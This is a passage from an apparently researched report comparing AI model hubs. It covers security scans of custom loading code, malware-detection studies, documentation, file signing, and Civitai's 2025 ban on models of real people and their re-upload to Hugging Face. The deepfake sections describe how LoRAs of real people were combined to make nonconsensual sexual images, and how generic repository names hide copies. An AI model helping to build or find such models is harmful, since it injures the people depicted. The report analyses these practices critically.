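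Half an hour may be too little for complicated code, and the estimate leaves out later changes to existing repositories. Delay would also be a problem, because the queue would be longest when users were most eager for new models. Siddiq and colleagues link the April peak to the releases of Meta's Llama 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3.

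## One study's measurements of code on five hubs

The monthly counts behind that staffing estimate come from a much larger dataset. Siddiq and colleagues collected the repositories with custom code on Hugging Face, OpenCSG, ModelScope, OpenMMLab and PyTorch Hub and ran the same analysis tools on all of them. The results still don't make the hubs comparable, because most findings concern careless code rather than malware, and the order of the hubs changes with the tool and the way of counting.

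### Choosing the hubs and finding the code

The researchers started from a list of 15 popular hubs that Zhao and colleagues compiled in July 2024. They kept a hub if it was open to the public, had a practical way to list all its repositories, and allowed custom code to run during loading. The hub's models also had to load through Transformers, PyTorch Hub's loading command, or a program built on one of these.

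Kaggle was fourth on the list, with 5,932 models, but was not among the final five. Siddiq and colleagues don't say which condition it failed. Civitai was not on the list. The results therefore provide no evidence about either hub.

The researchers counted a repository as having custom code if it had the tag `custom_code` or contained `tokenizer.py`, `__init__.py`, `hubconf.py` or any Python file whose name began with `modeling_`, `tokenization_` or `configuration_`. They skipped this test for OpenMMLab because it has its own loading library, and included every repository there.

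| Hub | All repositories | With custom code | Bandit | Semgrep | CodeQL | YARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 2,107,935 | 36,697 (1.74%) | 7.70% | 4.60% | 5.16% | 6.98% |
| OpenCSG | 192,556 | 6,165 (3.20%) | 31.92% | 4.54% | 0.50% | 0.39% |
| ModelScope | 68,736 | 3,193 (4.65%) | 6.73% | 15.94% | 5.04% | 6.26% |
| OpenMMLab | 16 | 16 (100%) | 75.00% | 12.50% | None | 75.00% |
| PyTorch Hub | 26 | 26 (100%) | 46.15% | 38.46% | None | 11.54% |

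The last four columns give the share of custom-code repositories in which each tool found at least one problem. The 100% figures for OpenMMLab and PyTorch Hub result from how those hubs work and how the researchers counted, so they don't indicate unusual recklessness. These hubs are also so small that adding or removing one repository changes a rate by several percentage points.

Many repositories contain Python files that never run when someone loads the model, such as old training scripts. To exclude these, the researchers used a program called JARVIS to build a call graph, a map of which functions call which. JARVIS started from the files that the loading software runs first and followed every call and import it could resolve. The researchers discarded the files it didn't reach, which left 67,009 of the 128,487 Python files, or about 52%.

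This filter is sensible because a flaw in an unused training script does not harm someone who only loads the model. But the files that Python code imports and the functions it calls can depend on values set while it runs, and JARVIS can miss these steps because it never runs the code. Siddiq and colleagues therefore treat their results as lower bounds. Attackers who want to hide code have a reason to use these techniques. The filter can also leave out a script that visitors start by hand, which was the method given in the fake Privacy Filter's model card.

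### What the four tools flagged

Bandit checks the structure of Python code for risky practices, such as weak encryption or a password written into the program. On Hugging Face, 78% of its findings were assert statements, which stop a program if some condition is false. Bandit flags them because Python skips them in optimised mode, so they make poor security checks. In model code, an assert typically checks something like whether two blocks of numbers have matching sizes, and an attacker gains little if that check is skipped.

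The next-largest group on Hugging Face is 10,097 findings of supposed hard-coded passwords, many of which are probably not passwords. Bandit's *B105*, the documentation for one such check, lists "token" among the words that make a variable look like a password, and warns that the check can be noisy. According to the source code in Bandit's *general hardcoded password*, any variable name ending in `_token` matches. A token is often a secret key in web development, but the pieces of text that a language model processes are also called tokens. Files that prepare text for a model routinely define variables such as `pad_token`, the filler that brings short inputs up to length, and the researchers selected repositories partly because they contained such files.

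Bandit's most severe findings were rare. The most common one on Hugging Face, with 56 cases, concerns a template setting that matters mainly when a program builds web pages. On OpenCSG, the most common was code that starts another program through a command shell, with 35 cases. A medium-severity finding deserves more attention. Bandit flagged code on Hugging Face 3,803 times for downloading further files from the hub unsafely, typically without specifying an exact version, so the files can change later. Some developers in the discussions that Siddiq and colleagues read confused specifying a version with giving permission to run code.

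Siddiq and colleagues defend these results by citing earlier research in which 90.79% of Bandit's findings were correct. That research examined other code, and a "correct" finding may mean only that the flagged line is an assert.

Semgrep compares code with a library of patterns, and its results look more serious. About a third of its findings on Hugging Face concern pickles in PyTorch code, and about a tenth concern `eval`, which runs text as code. Either could let an attacker in if the file or text came from an untrusted source. But the most frequent rule, "numpy in pytorch", accounts for 42% of the findings on Hugging Face, 29% on OpenCSG and 43% on ModelScope. It is almost certainly Trail of Bits' *numpy-in-pytorch-modules*, a performance rule that flags code mixing NumPy with PyTorch because this is inefficient and can cause trouble with ONNX.

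The "numpy in pytorch" findings probably did not come from Trail of Bits' similarly named security rule, *numpy-in-pytorch-datasets*, which concerns random numbers and carries a code from a standard list of software weaknesses. On ModelScope, the published percentages imply 756 Semgrep findings but only 429 weakness codes. The difference, 327, is exactly the number of "numpy in pytorch" findings there, so these apparently had no code. Over 40% of the Semgrep findings on ModelScope are therefore probably advice about efficiency.

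CodeQL turns a program into a database and traces how data moves through it. On each of the three large hubs, more than 95% of its alerts were for possible timing attacks, in which someone guesses a secret by measuring how long a program takes to reject each wrong guess. A login page can face that threat because it holds a secret and answers repeated guesses from strangers, but a model loading on a laptop usually does neither. Confusion over the word "token" may have contributed too, but Siddiq and colleagues give no examples that would show whether it did.

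YARA is the only one of the four tools made for finding malware. It searches files for known sequences of text or bytes, and the researchers gave it 7,657 public rules. About 83% of its matches on Hugging Face, 24,778 in all, were for JT, Siemens's format for 3D engineering designs. A collection made up mostly of text models is unlikely to hold that many engineering designs, but a loose rule could explain the matches. The National Archives' signature for JT files requires only the word "Version" at the start and "JT" a few characters later. Siddiq and colleagues don't print the YARA rule they used, so this is a guess. Even a correct match would only identify a file format, not malware. The public collection *Yara rules* includes a similar warning that a match on one of its generic rules does not make a program malicious.

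The next most common matches on Hugging Face were for code that detects virtual machines, simulated computers that analysts often use to study malware. Malicious programs check for them to avoid being caught, but harmless software also has reasons to check. Hugging Face had 1,260 matches for each of two brands of virtual machine, and ModelScope had 164 for each, which suggests that the same passages set off both rules. In their results, Siddiq and colleagues describe such matches as indicators, not confirmed malicious behaviour, but in their conclusion they call them "malicious code", which the evidence does not support.

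The researchers also tried ClamAV, PickleScan and two other scanners used on model files. None found anything in the code that runs at load time. This is weak evidence that the code is safe, because these scanners mainly look for threats inside stored models and not in the Python files that accompany them. The study therefore has no count of confirmed malware for any hub.

### Why the results do not rank the hubs

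Bandit and Semgrep give opposite results on whether OpenCSG or ModelScope has the safer custom code, so either result alone could mislead. Bandit reported findings in 31.92% of OpenCSG's custom-code repositories, almost five times ModelScope's 6.73%. Semgrep reported findings in 4.54% of OpenCSG's and 15.94% of ModelScope's.

Even a single tool can produce different orders, as a recalculation from the published counts shows.

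| Recalculated measure | Hugging Face | OpenCSG | ModelScope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repositories with a Semgrep finding, as a share of all repositories | 0.08% | 0.15% | 0.74% |
| Repositories with a Bandit finding, as a share of all repositories | 0.13% | 1.02% | 0.31% |
| Bandit findings per custom-code repository | 2.6 | 3.1 | 6.5 |

Semgrep flagged 1,691 repositories on Hugging Face, 280 on OpenCSG and 509 on ModelScope. Hugging Face and OpenCSG have nearly the same rate of flagged repositories among those with custom code. Among all repositories, OpenCSG's rate is nearly twice Hugging Face's and ModelScope's is about nine times Hugging Face's, but these rates also depend on how common custom code is on each hub.

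Both calculations are reasonable. The first suits someone who has already decided to run custom code. The second gives the odds for a repository picked at random, which is not how people choose models. Weighting the results by downloads would come closer to what users face, but Siddiq and colleagues did not do this.

Of the three hubs, ModelScope has the lowest share of custom-code repositories with a Bandit finding but the most findings per repository, because about 20,700 findings are concentrated in 215 repositories. Whether it ranks best or worst therefore depends on whether a project with a hundred flagged asserts counts once or a hundred times.

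The hubs also hold different kinds of code. Text generation accounts for 64.4% of the custom models on Hugging Face but only 21.8% on OpenCSG, where speech models are more common. ModelScope's custom models are mostly scientific or specialised. OpenCSG's rate depends heavily on the batch of repositories that appeared in August 2024, and if many of those share a file, the tools counted the same flaw many times. Repository size matters too. Siddiq and colleagues counted 16 repositories on OpenMMLab, where Zhao and colleagues had counted 2,404 models. A repository that serves so many models probably has a lot of code, so it is more likely to contain at least one assert.

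### What a fair malware comparison would need

A later study, Ali and Case's *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026), comes closer to comparing malware. It describes ModelShield, a program that loads and runs a model and records the system calls the model makes. The program flags a model as malicious only if the model does something harmful, such as opening a reverse shell. Among models uploaded between 25 March and 5 May 2026, ModelShield found 41 malicious ones out of 105,000 on Hugging Face and none out of 30,000 on ModelScope or 10,000 on Kaggle.

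At Hugging Face's rate, the ModelScope sample should have contained about 12 malicious models and the Kaggle sample about four, so chance alone is unlikely to explain why none were found in either. But most of the 41 look like security tests. The names of 31 include "bypass" or "poc", short for proof of concept, and four accounts uploaded 22 of them. Many names refer to a particular scanner. People who want to beat a scanner will upload their attempts where scanners are running, and Protect AI's bounty programme pays for reports of successful methods. Hugging Face's higher count may therefore be partly a side effect of its scanning.

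Ali and Case class only two of the 41 as real-world malware. One was the tiny fake Qwen2 file described earlier. The other was disguised as a LoRA, collected information about the computer and sent it to outside servers. At a rate of two per 105,000, the ModelScope sample would contain 0.6 such models on average and the Kaggle sample 0.2. Finding none would therefore be the most likely result for each, even if such malware were equally common on all three hubs.

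A fair comparison would need to separate tests from attacks and define "malicious" in advance. ModelShield missed 37 files in a standard set of 84 that other researchers had labelled malicious. Of those 37, 23 ran without doing anything harmful, and 16 of the 23 only printed text. A scanner that looks for dangerous instructions would count such a file as malicious, but ModelShield would not.

People would also have to check the scanners' alerts by hand. Ali and Case ran four conventional scanners on 10,000 models, and only eight of the 565 models flagged were malicious. ModelShield caught five of those eight, so relying on it alone would have missed the other three. The hubs' own warnings are no substitute, since Hugging Face had fully flagged only six of the 41 malicious models and partly flagged a seventh when the researchers scanned them.

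The samples would also need to match, with the same unit of counting, similar kinds of model and each mirrored copy counted once. They should cover custom code as well as weights, and researchers should collect the files soon after upload and check again later. If a hub removes malware quickly, a single late count will find little of it, making attackers seem rarer there than they are.

A large enough sample may be the hardest requirement to meet. At a rate of two real attacks per 105,000 models, researchers would need more than half a million models from each hub to expect ten attacks, and ModelScope had far fewer repositories than that when Siddiq and colleagues counted them. For the smaller hubs, tracing known malicious files from one site to another may be more informative than estimating an attack rate.

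## Documentation and proof of origin on each hub

Tracing a file from one hub to another is easiest when each hub records who made it, what they made it from and whether anyone has changed it since. Most of this information comes from uploaders, who can leave it out or get it wrong. Some hubs also check publishers' identities or sign files cryptographically.

### What a downloader can see

The ModelScope copy of Microsoft's Phi-3-mini mentioned earlier, for example, is under an account called LLM-Research, a name that doesn't identify Microsoft. A downloader could compare the hash, or fingerprint, of each file with that of Microsoft's original. If the hashes match, whatever the downloader knows about the original also applies to the copy. A mismatch is harder to interpret, because someone may have had a good reason to convert the weights to another format.

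This comparison works only if the downloader knows which model is the original. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* describes a field for naming the base model, along with fields for training datasets, licence and any newer version. Uploaders fill these in themselves, and the documentation describes no check that a model comes from the one named. In May 2026, the site added a filter that lists only base models, according to Hugging Face's *Changelog* (2026). If the filter relies on the same field, a derivative whose uploader left it blank would appear among the originals.

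Uploaders can also skip the card. Hugging Face's *Building a model card* states that cards "are not a requirement when publishing models". Hugging Face's *Model(s) Release Checklist* recommends describing a model's intended uses, limitations and biases. It also offers a template that fills the card with placeholders, so a card can have all the right headings but very little information.

| Hub and date of evidence | Description and origin | Versions and file hashes | Publisher's identity | Scan results |
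|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (2026) | Card optional, including base model, training data and licence | History of every commit; users can request an exact revision | Optional badge for organisations; optional signatures on commits | Labels from several scanners |
| Kaggle Models (2024–2025) | Uploader must document framework, weights and licence | Unclear | Experiment with signing | None documented |
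| Civitai (2026) | Unclear which fields are required | Separate versions, with hashes for each file | Unclear | Virus and pickle results for each file |
| ModelScope (October 2025) | Unclear which fields are required | Unclear | Unclear | None documented |

### The 2022 comparison of eight hubs

Jiang, Synovic and colleagues made an early attempt to compare hubs in *An Empirical Study of Artifacts and Security Risks* (2022). They found eight through Google searches and sorted them by who could publish. Hugging Face, with 60,904 models, was the only open hub. Five were gated, with staff reviewing submissions: TensorFlow Hub, PyTorch Hub, ONNX Model Zoo, Model Zoo and Modelhub. The other two, MATLAB Model Hub and Nvidia's NGC, were commercial and published only models from their own staff.

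Jiang and colleagues concluded that gated and commercial hubs avoid many of the risks of an open one, but with fewer models and less innovation. This is plausible, but they inferred it from the hubs' structure because they could not study the security practices of those seven hubs. They also wrote that many open hubs don't properly check that a downloaded file matches the uploaded one, although they had identified only one open hub.

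The study is also too old to cover ModelScope, Civitai or Kaggle's community uploads.

Its test of documented accuracy is less dated. The researchers looked at 239 Hugging Face models and found claims they could check for only 148: 136 of 160 sentiment-analysis models, 8 of 53 object-detection models and 4 of 26 image classifiers. Some models differed from their documented accuracy by more than 5%, including models from large companies such as Meta. A drop in accuracy can be a sign that someone has altered the weights, but users have little reason to suspect tampering if unaltered models often miss their documented scores too.

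### Incomplete documentation on Hugging Face

The same group then looked more closely at Hugging Face in *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (Jiang, Synovic and colleagues, 2023). They interviewed 12 users and analysed 63,182 model repositories copied in August 2022. Ten of the 12 users complained of missing details and nine had found that models performed differently from their descriptions, but only three raised security or privacy.

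Almost all of them considered popularity important when choosing a model. One said that "lots of downloads" made a model a good starting point. The fake Privacy Filter took advantage of this habit.

Even the ninth most downloaded model on the site, a version of the language model SpanBERT with 6.9 million downloads a month, had no model card. Few uploaders reported performance in the structured format that software can read. The share was highest for token classification models (which label individual words or parts of words), at 17%. Only 12 of 26,192 models for miscellaneous tasks had results in this format. These figures leave out results that uploaders gave in ordinary text, so they understate how many models had some performance information.

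*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) examined 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and found that 67% had a model card. The median card was about 238 words long, and the shortest was 11 characters.

Laufer and colleagues also found that derivative models tend to have shorter cards than their parents, with more template and automatically generated text, so a downloader often learns less about a derivative than about its parent. Licences tend to become more permissive, sometimes in conflict with the original's terms, so the licence on a derivative's page is weak evidence of what the original's owner allows.

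*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) examined 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. The researchers used a tool from OWASP, a software-security foundation, to turn each model's public information into an AI bill of materials, a machine-readable list of what a model consists of and where it came from. About 73% of these lists included a licence, 39% named a training dataset and 25% gave training settings. On average, the tool found only 19.5% of the model-card information it looks for.

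That last figure probably makes the cards look worse than they are. In another category, metadata, nearly every model scored exactly 40% because the tool filled in the same two of the five fields each time. Almost 98,000 uploaders are unlikely to have made identical omissions, so the tool may be unable to find some kinds of information. It may also miss facts that a person could read in a card's text.

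*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), which scored 100 Hugging Face cards, supports this reading. More than 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture, evaluation and computing needs. But several categories important for transparency appeared in fewer than half, and more than 80% had nothing on interpretability (how far people can explain the model's behaviour). The sample is small, but it makes sense that uploaders document what people need to run a model more often than what they need to judge it.

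Erfan and colleagues' figures for licences and datasets are more useful, since Hugging Face has standard fields for both. Downloaders usually can't tell from these fields what data a model was trained on, even for models that people use. It is hard to tell whether documentation has improved since 2022, because each study counted something different.

### What a verified badge confirms

An organisation on Hugging Face can ask for a verified badge. In 2022, according to Jiang and colleagues, organisations submitted their web domain and Hugging Face manually confirmed that they owned it. Hugging Face also reviews email domains, according to a reply to KhalidF in the Hugging Face forum thread *Organization email domain pending verification*. The badge therefore confirms who is behind an account but does not certify the files that the account publishes.

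A genuine badge can make a malicious file more convincing. According to the 2023 study, any member with write access could change all of an organisation's models, so an attacker needed only one such account. Hugging Face now lets paying organisations limit each team's access, which reduces this risk for those that use the feature.

The lack of a badge is weak evidence that an organisation is illegitimate. In the 2023 study, only 199 of 6,243 organisations (about 3%) had one, and most of the others were presumably legitimate but had never applied. Checking the account name is still worthwhile, since the fake Privacy Filter came from "Open-OSS", not OpenAI.

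### Version history and signed commits

Each Hugging Face repository uses Git, a version-control system that records every commit and its author's name. The history can show, for example, that someone replaced the weights last week in a model that had not changed for two years. The author's name is weaker evidence because Git lets people enter any name. Hugging Face's *Signing commits with GPG* gives the example of someone committing changes as Elon Musk. Hugging Face controls who may upload to a repository, but this does not prove who wrote a particular change.

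Authors on Hugging Face can prove that a commit is theirs by signing it with a private key and adding the matching public key to their account. Hugging Face labels the commit "Verified" if it can confirm the signature and "Unverified" if it can't. Unsigned commits have no label. In August 2022, only 132 of the 63,182 repositories (0.21%) had any signed commits.

*Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) found that Hugging Face had no stated policy on signing. Maven Central, the main site for Java packages, has required signatures since 2005. The low use of signing on Hugging Face is therefore partly because the hub leaves the choice to uploaders.

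The researchers also had trouble checking Hugging Face's signatures independently. Hugging Face did not publish its users' public keys, and few of the keys were on public key servers, so the researchers had to rely on the website's labels. According to a reply in *Location of Public GPG Keys*, an undated thread on the company's forum, Hugging Face had discussed publishing the keys but had no date for doing so. Without the keys, users can't check a "Verified" label themselves and have to trust Hugging Face's own systems.

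Developers often publish models through automated systems, which used to need a stored Hugging Face password or access key. Since June 2026, these systems can prove their identity without one, which leaves less for an attacker to steal. This makes unauthorised uploads harder but doesn't add a signature to the files.

### How model signing works

Model signing covers a whole set of files and works outside the hub that hosts them. Google (2025) announced the first stable version of a free signing library, developed with Nvidia and HiddenLayer. Two months later, Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, described a standard format for the signatures. The process has four steps:

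1. The publisher's software calculates a hash for every file in the model's folder.
2. It puts the hashes in a list, the manifest, and signs the list with the publisher's private key.
3. The publisher distributes the signature as a separate file alongside the model.
4. The user's software recalculates the hashes, compares them with the list and checks the signature with the publisher's public key.

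If anyone changes a file after signing, its hash no longer matches and the check fails. The check can also catch added files. IBM's *Signature verification* guide tells users of its Granite language models to make sure, before they start, that they have not added, removed or modified anything. So if an attacker copied a signed model and added a malicious Python file, the original signature would no longer be valid.

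The attacker could still delete the signature or sign the altered model under another name, so users need to know whose signature to expect. IBM's instructions include the exact email address that should appear.

Private keys are inconvenient to protect, so the format also works with Sigstore, a free signing service. The publisher logs in with an existing account and receives a short-lived certificate. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that the service records each signature in a public log. A publisher could search this log for signatures that someone else made in its name.

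A model's signature is an ordinary file, so a mirror can copy it along with the model, but it may leave behind the original hub's scan labels. A user could then check a copy on ModelScope against the original publisher's signature. The check would pass only if the mirror had copied every signed file exactly.

Users usually have to check a model's signature themselves, and most home users probably never do. Nvidia's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* tells them to install a tool, download the model and its signature, fetch Nvidia's certificate and run a command. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) found that checking signatures at download was still manual. Red Hat distributes software that can check a model before it starts on a company's servers, but only for jobs that an administrator has labelled.

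An attacker can sign malware too, and a valid signature doesn't show whether a model was tampered with before the publisher signed it. OpenSSF notes that nothing on Kaggle or Hugging Face indicates whether an uploaded model matches what its developers intended during training. Signing right after training would leave less time for tampering, but a model trained on poisoned data could still have a valid signature.

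### Which hubs support it

Nvidia has signed every model it publishes on NGC since March 2025. Its example of a signed model is a page for Meta's Llama 3.1, which shows a description, a version number, the date of the last change (14 April 2025), the size and a "Signed" badge. The signature is Nvidia's, so it shows that the files are the ones Nvidia published. To be confident that they match Meta's release, a user would have to compare them with Meta's files or trust that Nvidia did.

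Hugging Face's documentation covers signed commits but not model signatures. Publishers can add a model signature without a hub's help. IBM supplies a signature file with Granite, though it still calls the feature experimental. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the signing library's developers designed it so that hubs such as Hugging Face and Kaggle could build it in and check signatures at upload. It is unclear whether ModelScope or Civitai supports signing.

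It is also unclear whether model signing is live on Kaggle. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) first describes signing as integrated into Kaggle, then calls the work a prototype and an experiment. In the prototype, Kaggle automatically signed each model during upload, using the uploader's Kaggle identity, and displayed the result. Publishers would hardly notice this process, and it would be much easier than managing keys. But someone who took over an account would also get valid signatures on the models they uploaded.

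OpenSSF writes that users would no longer have to guess whether a model came from "Meta" or a spoofed account. That is true only if Kaggle has first confirmed which account belongs to Meta, since an impostor's uploads would also carry valid signatures under the impostor's account.

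## Models of real people: banned on Civitai, re-uploaded to Hugging Face

In May 2025 Civitai banned all models made to depict real people, after hosting tens of thousands of them. By July, users had re-uploaded more than 5,000 of the deleted models to Hugging Face.

Most of these models are LoRAs trained on photographs of one person so that an ordinary image model can reproduce that person's likeness. Researchers call them deepfake models. *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* (Maiberg, 2025) explains that people made pornography by downloading a LoRA of a real person and another for a sexual act, then combining the two on their own computers or a cloud service. Civitai had always banned the resulting pictures, but it hosted both kinds of LoRA.

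### Counting the models before the ban

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) first collected every Civitai model with a tag that creators used for famous people. It found 34,439 models, downloaded 14.9 million times since Civitai launched in November 2022. Users uploaded almost 2,400 of them in December 2024, the last month in the data.

The count depends on creators using the tag correctly. After an initial check, the researchers concluded that almost all the tagged models were meant to generate photorealistic images of identifiable people. Some of those people were hardly famous, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. About half of the 2,804 uploaders had shared only one such model, but one account had uploaded 975.

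Hawkins and colleagues give an overall total of almost 35,000 models across Civitai and Hugging Face, but they did not search both hubs the same way, and all 34,439 tagged models were on Civitai. To compare the hubs, they took a separate sample of 15,349 image models whose names mentioned Stable Diffusion or one newer model family. They left out models with few downloads, then judged from each name and description whether the model was for depicting an identifiable person.

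| Sample of image models, up to December 2024 | Hugging Face | Civitai |
|---|---|---|
| Models in the sample | 5,158 | 10,191 |
| Models of identifiable people | 197 (3.8%) | 1,884 (18.5%) |
| Models with openly sexual names | 222 (4.3%) | 397 (3.9%) |
| Downloads of the models of identifiable people | About 78,000 in a month | About 1.48 million in total |

Civitai had almost ten times as many models of identifiable people. The percentages are harder to compare because the Civitai sample included only LoRAs, the usual type for depicting real people. The download figures cover different periods, so they can't be compared. Models with openly sexual names were about equally common on both hubs, which suggests Civitai stood out more for its models of real people than for sexual content in general. About 96% of the deepfake models in the sample depicted women.

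### Civitai's ban

In spring 2025, payment companies pressed Civitai to restrict what it hosted. It banned several kinds of extreme sexual content, stopped creators from earning money on depictions of real people and made those depictions harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. These steps did not satisfy its payment processor. On 20 May, Civitai announced that the processor had stopped serving it, so the site could no longer take credit cards.

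Two days later, Civitai banned all content depicting real people. The ban in Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) covers celebrities and private individuals, even if the picture is innocent. It includes fan art of a film character with the actor's face. Civitai told uploaders that they could still access their own files for "a short period of time" before it removed them. It gave no exact deadline, but said it had to finish the change that week.

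Civitai also cited the EU's AI Act and the US Take It Down Act, which President Trump had just signed. Maiberg says the American law makes platforms liable for sexual deepfakes. But neither the US nor the UK had explicitly banned distributing tools for making them, according to *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, a July 2025 article in the AI publication Transformer. The payment companies were probably the more immediate cause of the ban, since Civitai said it was required to continue talks with new payment partners. Civitai hoped to readmit some models later if it could develop a way to verify consent.

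Before the ban, when Civitai announced its earlier restrictions, some users organised on Discord to archive models. The group had more than 100 members by 27 May, but Civitai had already made many models inaccessible. One member complained that "many thousands" could no longer be saved.

### The copies on Hugging Face

Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic, researchers at the University of Zurich, found that Civitai had deleted at least 50,000 models of real people after changing its policy. They gave a list of the deleted models to a reporter, who used it to trace copies on Hugging Face. 404 Media published his findings in July 2025 as *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

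The Zurich figure is well above the 34,439 that Hawkins and colleagues counted, but the two are compatible. If uploads had continued at December 2024's rate, the earlier count would have reached about 46,000 by the time of the ban, and it would have missed models whose creators did not use the tag.

The 5,000 figure is good evidence of an organised effort to re-upload the models, but a poor basis for concluding that 10% of the deleted models survived. 404 Media does not report how many of the 50,000 it looked for, or whether it counted duplicate copies separately. People may also have kept models on their own computers or uploaded them to other sites.

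The uploaders gave their repositories generic names that did not identify the person. A visitor could not tell from the page what a model was for, and a woman who searched Hugging Face for her own name would not find it. Hawkins and colleagues' sampling method would also miss these copies, because it relied on names and descriptions.

Hugging Face did not answer 404 Media's repeated requests for comment, but it did reply to Transformer, which had found dozens of models explicitly designed to make pornographic images of female celebrities. Brigitte Tousignant, the company's head of communications, said its team was always working to identify content that broke the guidelines and asked people to report any they knew of. She did not respond when asked whether the company was searching for this material itself.

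Transformer sent Hugging Face links to the models it had reviewed. By 24 July 2025, Hugging Face had removed some but not all of them, and the most prolific uploaders still had their accounts. Transformer quickly found many more such models from the same people.

About a year later, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* reported that Hugging Face had removed some or all of the material from the accounts in the first investigation, including a model that sexualised a teenage-looking likeness of an actress. Most of the accounts still existed. Transformer also found a user with more than a dozen tools for making fake nude images of political figures, including members of Congress. Neither publication has reported a new count of the original 5,000 copies, so it is unclear how many are still available.

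### What the ban achieved

The ban made the models much harder to find and use. Creators on Civitai usually named a model after the person it depicted, and many added sample pictures. The Hugging Face pages are generic and of little use to someone who doesn't already know what they contain. Creators also lost the ability to earn tips on Civitai, although tips for all the tagged models had totaled only about $1,500.

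There is some evidence that this inconvenienced people who made pornography of real people without their consent. Maiberg followed a chat group for such material, where users complained that models had disappeared, and a prolific creator said the removals had affected them. But these complaints are from the first few days and don't show whether people went on to make fewer images.

The extra difficulty probably matters most to people with little technical skill, though others may help them. *Characterizing Resource Sharing Practices on Underground Internet Forum Synthetic Non-Consensual Intimate Image* (Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) describes how people who make this material exchange resources and strategies across several platforms. One skilled member of such a community could save a model and pass it to many others.

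Civitai could remove its own copies but not those people had already downloaded. People could also train a replacement for a lost model. Hawkins and colleagues found creators who had trained models on as few as 20 photographs, and a home computer was enough. This puts private individuals at risk as well as celebrities. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of an anonymous online community, describes how the targets of fake nude images expanded from celebrities to ordinary people.

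Private individuals are also the hardest group for Civitai to protect. As Maiberg points out, an automated system can't recognise someone who isn't well known, so Civitai may not notice a new model of a schoolteacher or a former partner unless someone reports it.

### Written rules and actual enforcement

| | Civitai | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual images of real people | Banned before and after May 2025 | Banned without explicit consent |
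| Models of real people | Allowed until May 2025, then banned | Sources disagree on what the rules cover |
| Evidence of enforcement | Mass deletion in 2025; uneven control of paid requests before that | Some removals after journalists sent links; many similar models stayed up |

Before May 2025, Civitai's rules focused on what visitors saw on the site. In what Hawkins and colleagues call a loophole, a creator could publish a model of an actress as long as the sample pictures were not suggestive, even if the description made clear that the model could produce nudity.

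Hugging Face's rules appeared stricter. Hawkins and colleagues quote a clause against publishing content without the explicit consent of the people represented. They thought nearly 200 models on the site probably broke it. But in July 2025, 404 Media found nothing in the policy that explicitly forbade models of real people. Hugging Face may have changed the wording by then, or the two sources may have interpreted "content" differently.

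The wording in May 2026 leaves the same doubt. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' policies, records that Hugging Face bans sexual content "created without explicit consent". A LoRA of someone's face is not necessarily sexual content, even if most people download it to make some. According to ConductAtlas, Hugging Face also reserves the right to moderate other content and calls consent "a core value" in such decisions. It could therefore remove these models without writing a new rule.

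Hugging Face seems to have had grounds to act against models of real people, but it applied them inconsistently. According to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi But Not of Biden*, a company co-founder removed one model that imitated a political figure, partly because the company's terms forbade impersonation without consent. Hugging Face continued to host similar models of Joe Biden.

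Civitai had enforcement problems too, particularly with bounties, in which a user describes a model or picture and offers a reward in the site's currency to whoever produces it. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) covers 4,847 bounties from October 2023 to January 2025. It uses Civitai's own image ratings to identify adult requests. A language model found possible requests for real people, and a human then checked them.

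They confirmed 323 requests for depictions of real people, or 6.7% of the total. Of these, 289 targeted women and 31 targeted men. Only 24 were explicit by Civitai's ratings. That count may understate the demand for pornography, since a requester could use non-explicit sample pictures and make explicit images later.

Civitai was supposed to display a notice on requests for real people. The notice told users they could make only non-sexual images for non-commercial purposes, and it gave the person depicted a way to ask for removal. It appeared on 85.6% of non-explicit requests but only 58.3% of explicit ones, where it was most needed. The lower figure is not very precise because it comes from just 24 requests, ten of which had no notice.

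In August 2024 Civitai banned bounties for real people, but such requests continued. Ghosh and colleagues don't report how many came after the ban, so it is hard to tell whether the ban reduced them. Their data also end almost four months before Civitai extended the ban to the whole site. The data suggest that Civitai enforced the earlier, narrower rule weakly, but it may have enforced the wider ban better once its card payments were at risk.

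Civitai seems to have been more effective against sexual images of children. Hawkins and colleagues found no models designed to depict minors photorealistically. Civitai had reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child sexual abuse material, and removing five to ten models a month. We don't know how many it missed, but these figures suggest that a hub can enforce a content rule when it looks for violations itself.

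Hugging Face's public documentation puts more emphasis on reports from users. According to its *Moderation* page, reporting a repository opens a public discussion. This is a poor system for someone who has found a sexual model of herself, because the report could draw more people to it. She can email the company instead, but either way she first has to find the model, and the generic names make that unlikely.

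GitHub has a better rule for this situation. GitHub's *Synthetic Media and AI Tools* says the site considers a project's settings, marketing, documentation and links to other sites when judging whether it is intended for a prohibited use. This context can help when a file's name is meaningless but the account's purpose is obvious. One of the prolific uploaders that Transformer found on Hugging Face, for example, mentioned the Civitai archive in their profile.

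Hugging Face could also check new uploads against the fingerprints on the Zurich researchers' list, much as Civitai now looks for copied models. But an uploader could evade the check by trivially changing a file.

### AI Forensics' tests of hosted apps

Someone who wants a fake nude image may not need to download a model, because visitors can use Hugging Face's hosted applications, called Spaces, in a web browser. In July 2026, Bouchaud and Semenzin published *Unmoderated by Design*, which describes the results of three tests of Spaces by AI Forensics, a European non-profit.

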